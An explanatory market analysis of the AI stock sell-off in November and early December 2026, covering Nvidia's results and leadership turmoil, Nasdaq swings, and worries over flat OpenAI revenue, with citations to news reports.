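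By then, Nvidia's share price was a poor measure of AI demand. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), a machine-written summary, reported that the shares fell about 13% after the results. It also mentioned changes in Nvidia's leadership and an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive shortly before the results and returned the following week.

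The wider market kept falling for much of November. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq closed at 23,586 on 25 November, even though shares had recovered most of that day's early losses. Two days later it was back up to 24,130. KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* called the week Wall Street's best in more than a year.

Despite that recovery, the Nasdaq was heading for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). It had lost about 1,310 points since 30 October. It fell about 1,420 points on 5 November alone, so without that day it would have been slightly up for the month.

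Reuters blamed fears of tougher AI regulation and expectations that interest rates would stay high. Traders had become almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December, after reports of faster economic growth and higher inflation. Rates may therefore have limited the recovery, though they did not trigger the fall on 5 November.

On 4 December, the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,187, which was 0.5% below its 5 November close and about 12% below its record. The lack of a lasting recovery is evidence against Lerner's view that investors had merely overreacted. It is not conclusive, because new bad news could have cut a recovery short.

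U.S. stocks fell on 4 December amid worries about OpenAI's revenue. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) said OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. Flat revenue is a more serious problem than growth that is no longer accelerating.

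Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI ran at $40 billion a year in the third quarter, about four fifths of OpenAI's own annualized revenue. OpenAI will need even more money from investors to pay for the capacity it has ordered unless its sales start growing again. Shares of other companies that depend on AI customers fell sharply, including CoreWeave's, which were down 12% during trading.

Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% that day after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Senators had also questioned Huang the day before about Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. Both problems could hurt Nvidia even if demand for its chips stayed strong.

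Interest rates are again a poor explanation. The ten-year yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02% after a weak employment report, and the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) noted that more shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling. The losses were concentrated in technology, much as they had been on 30 October. But this time none of the hyperscalers had just reported earnings, and the bad news came from one of their largest customers.
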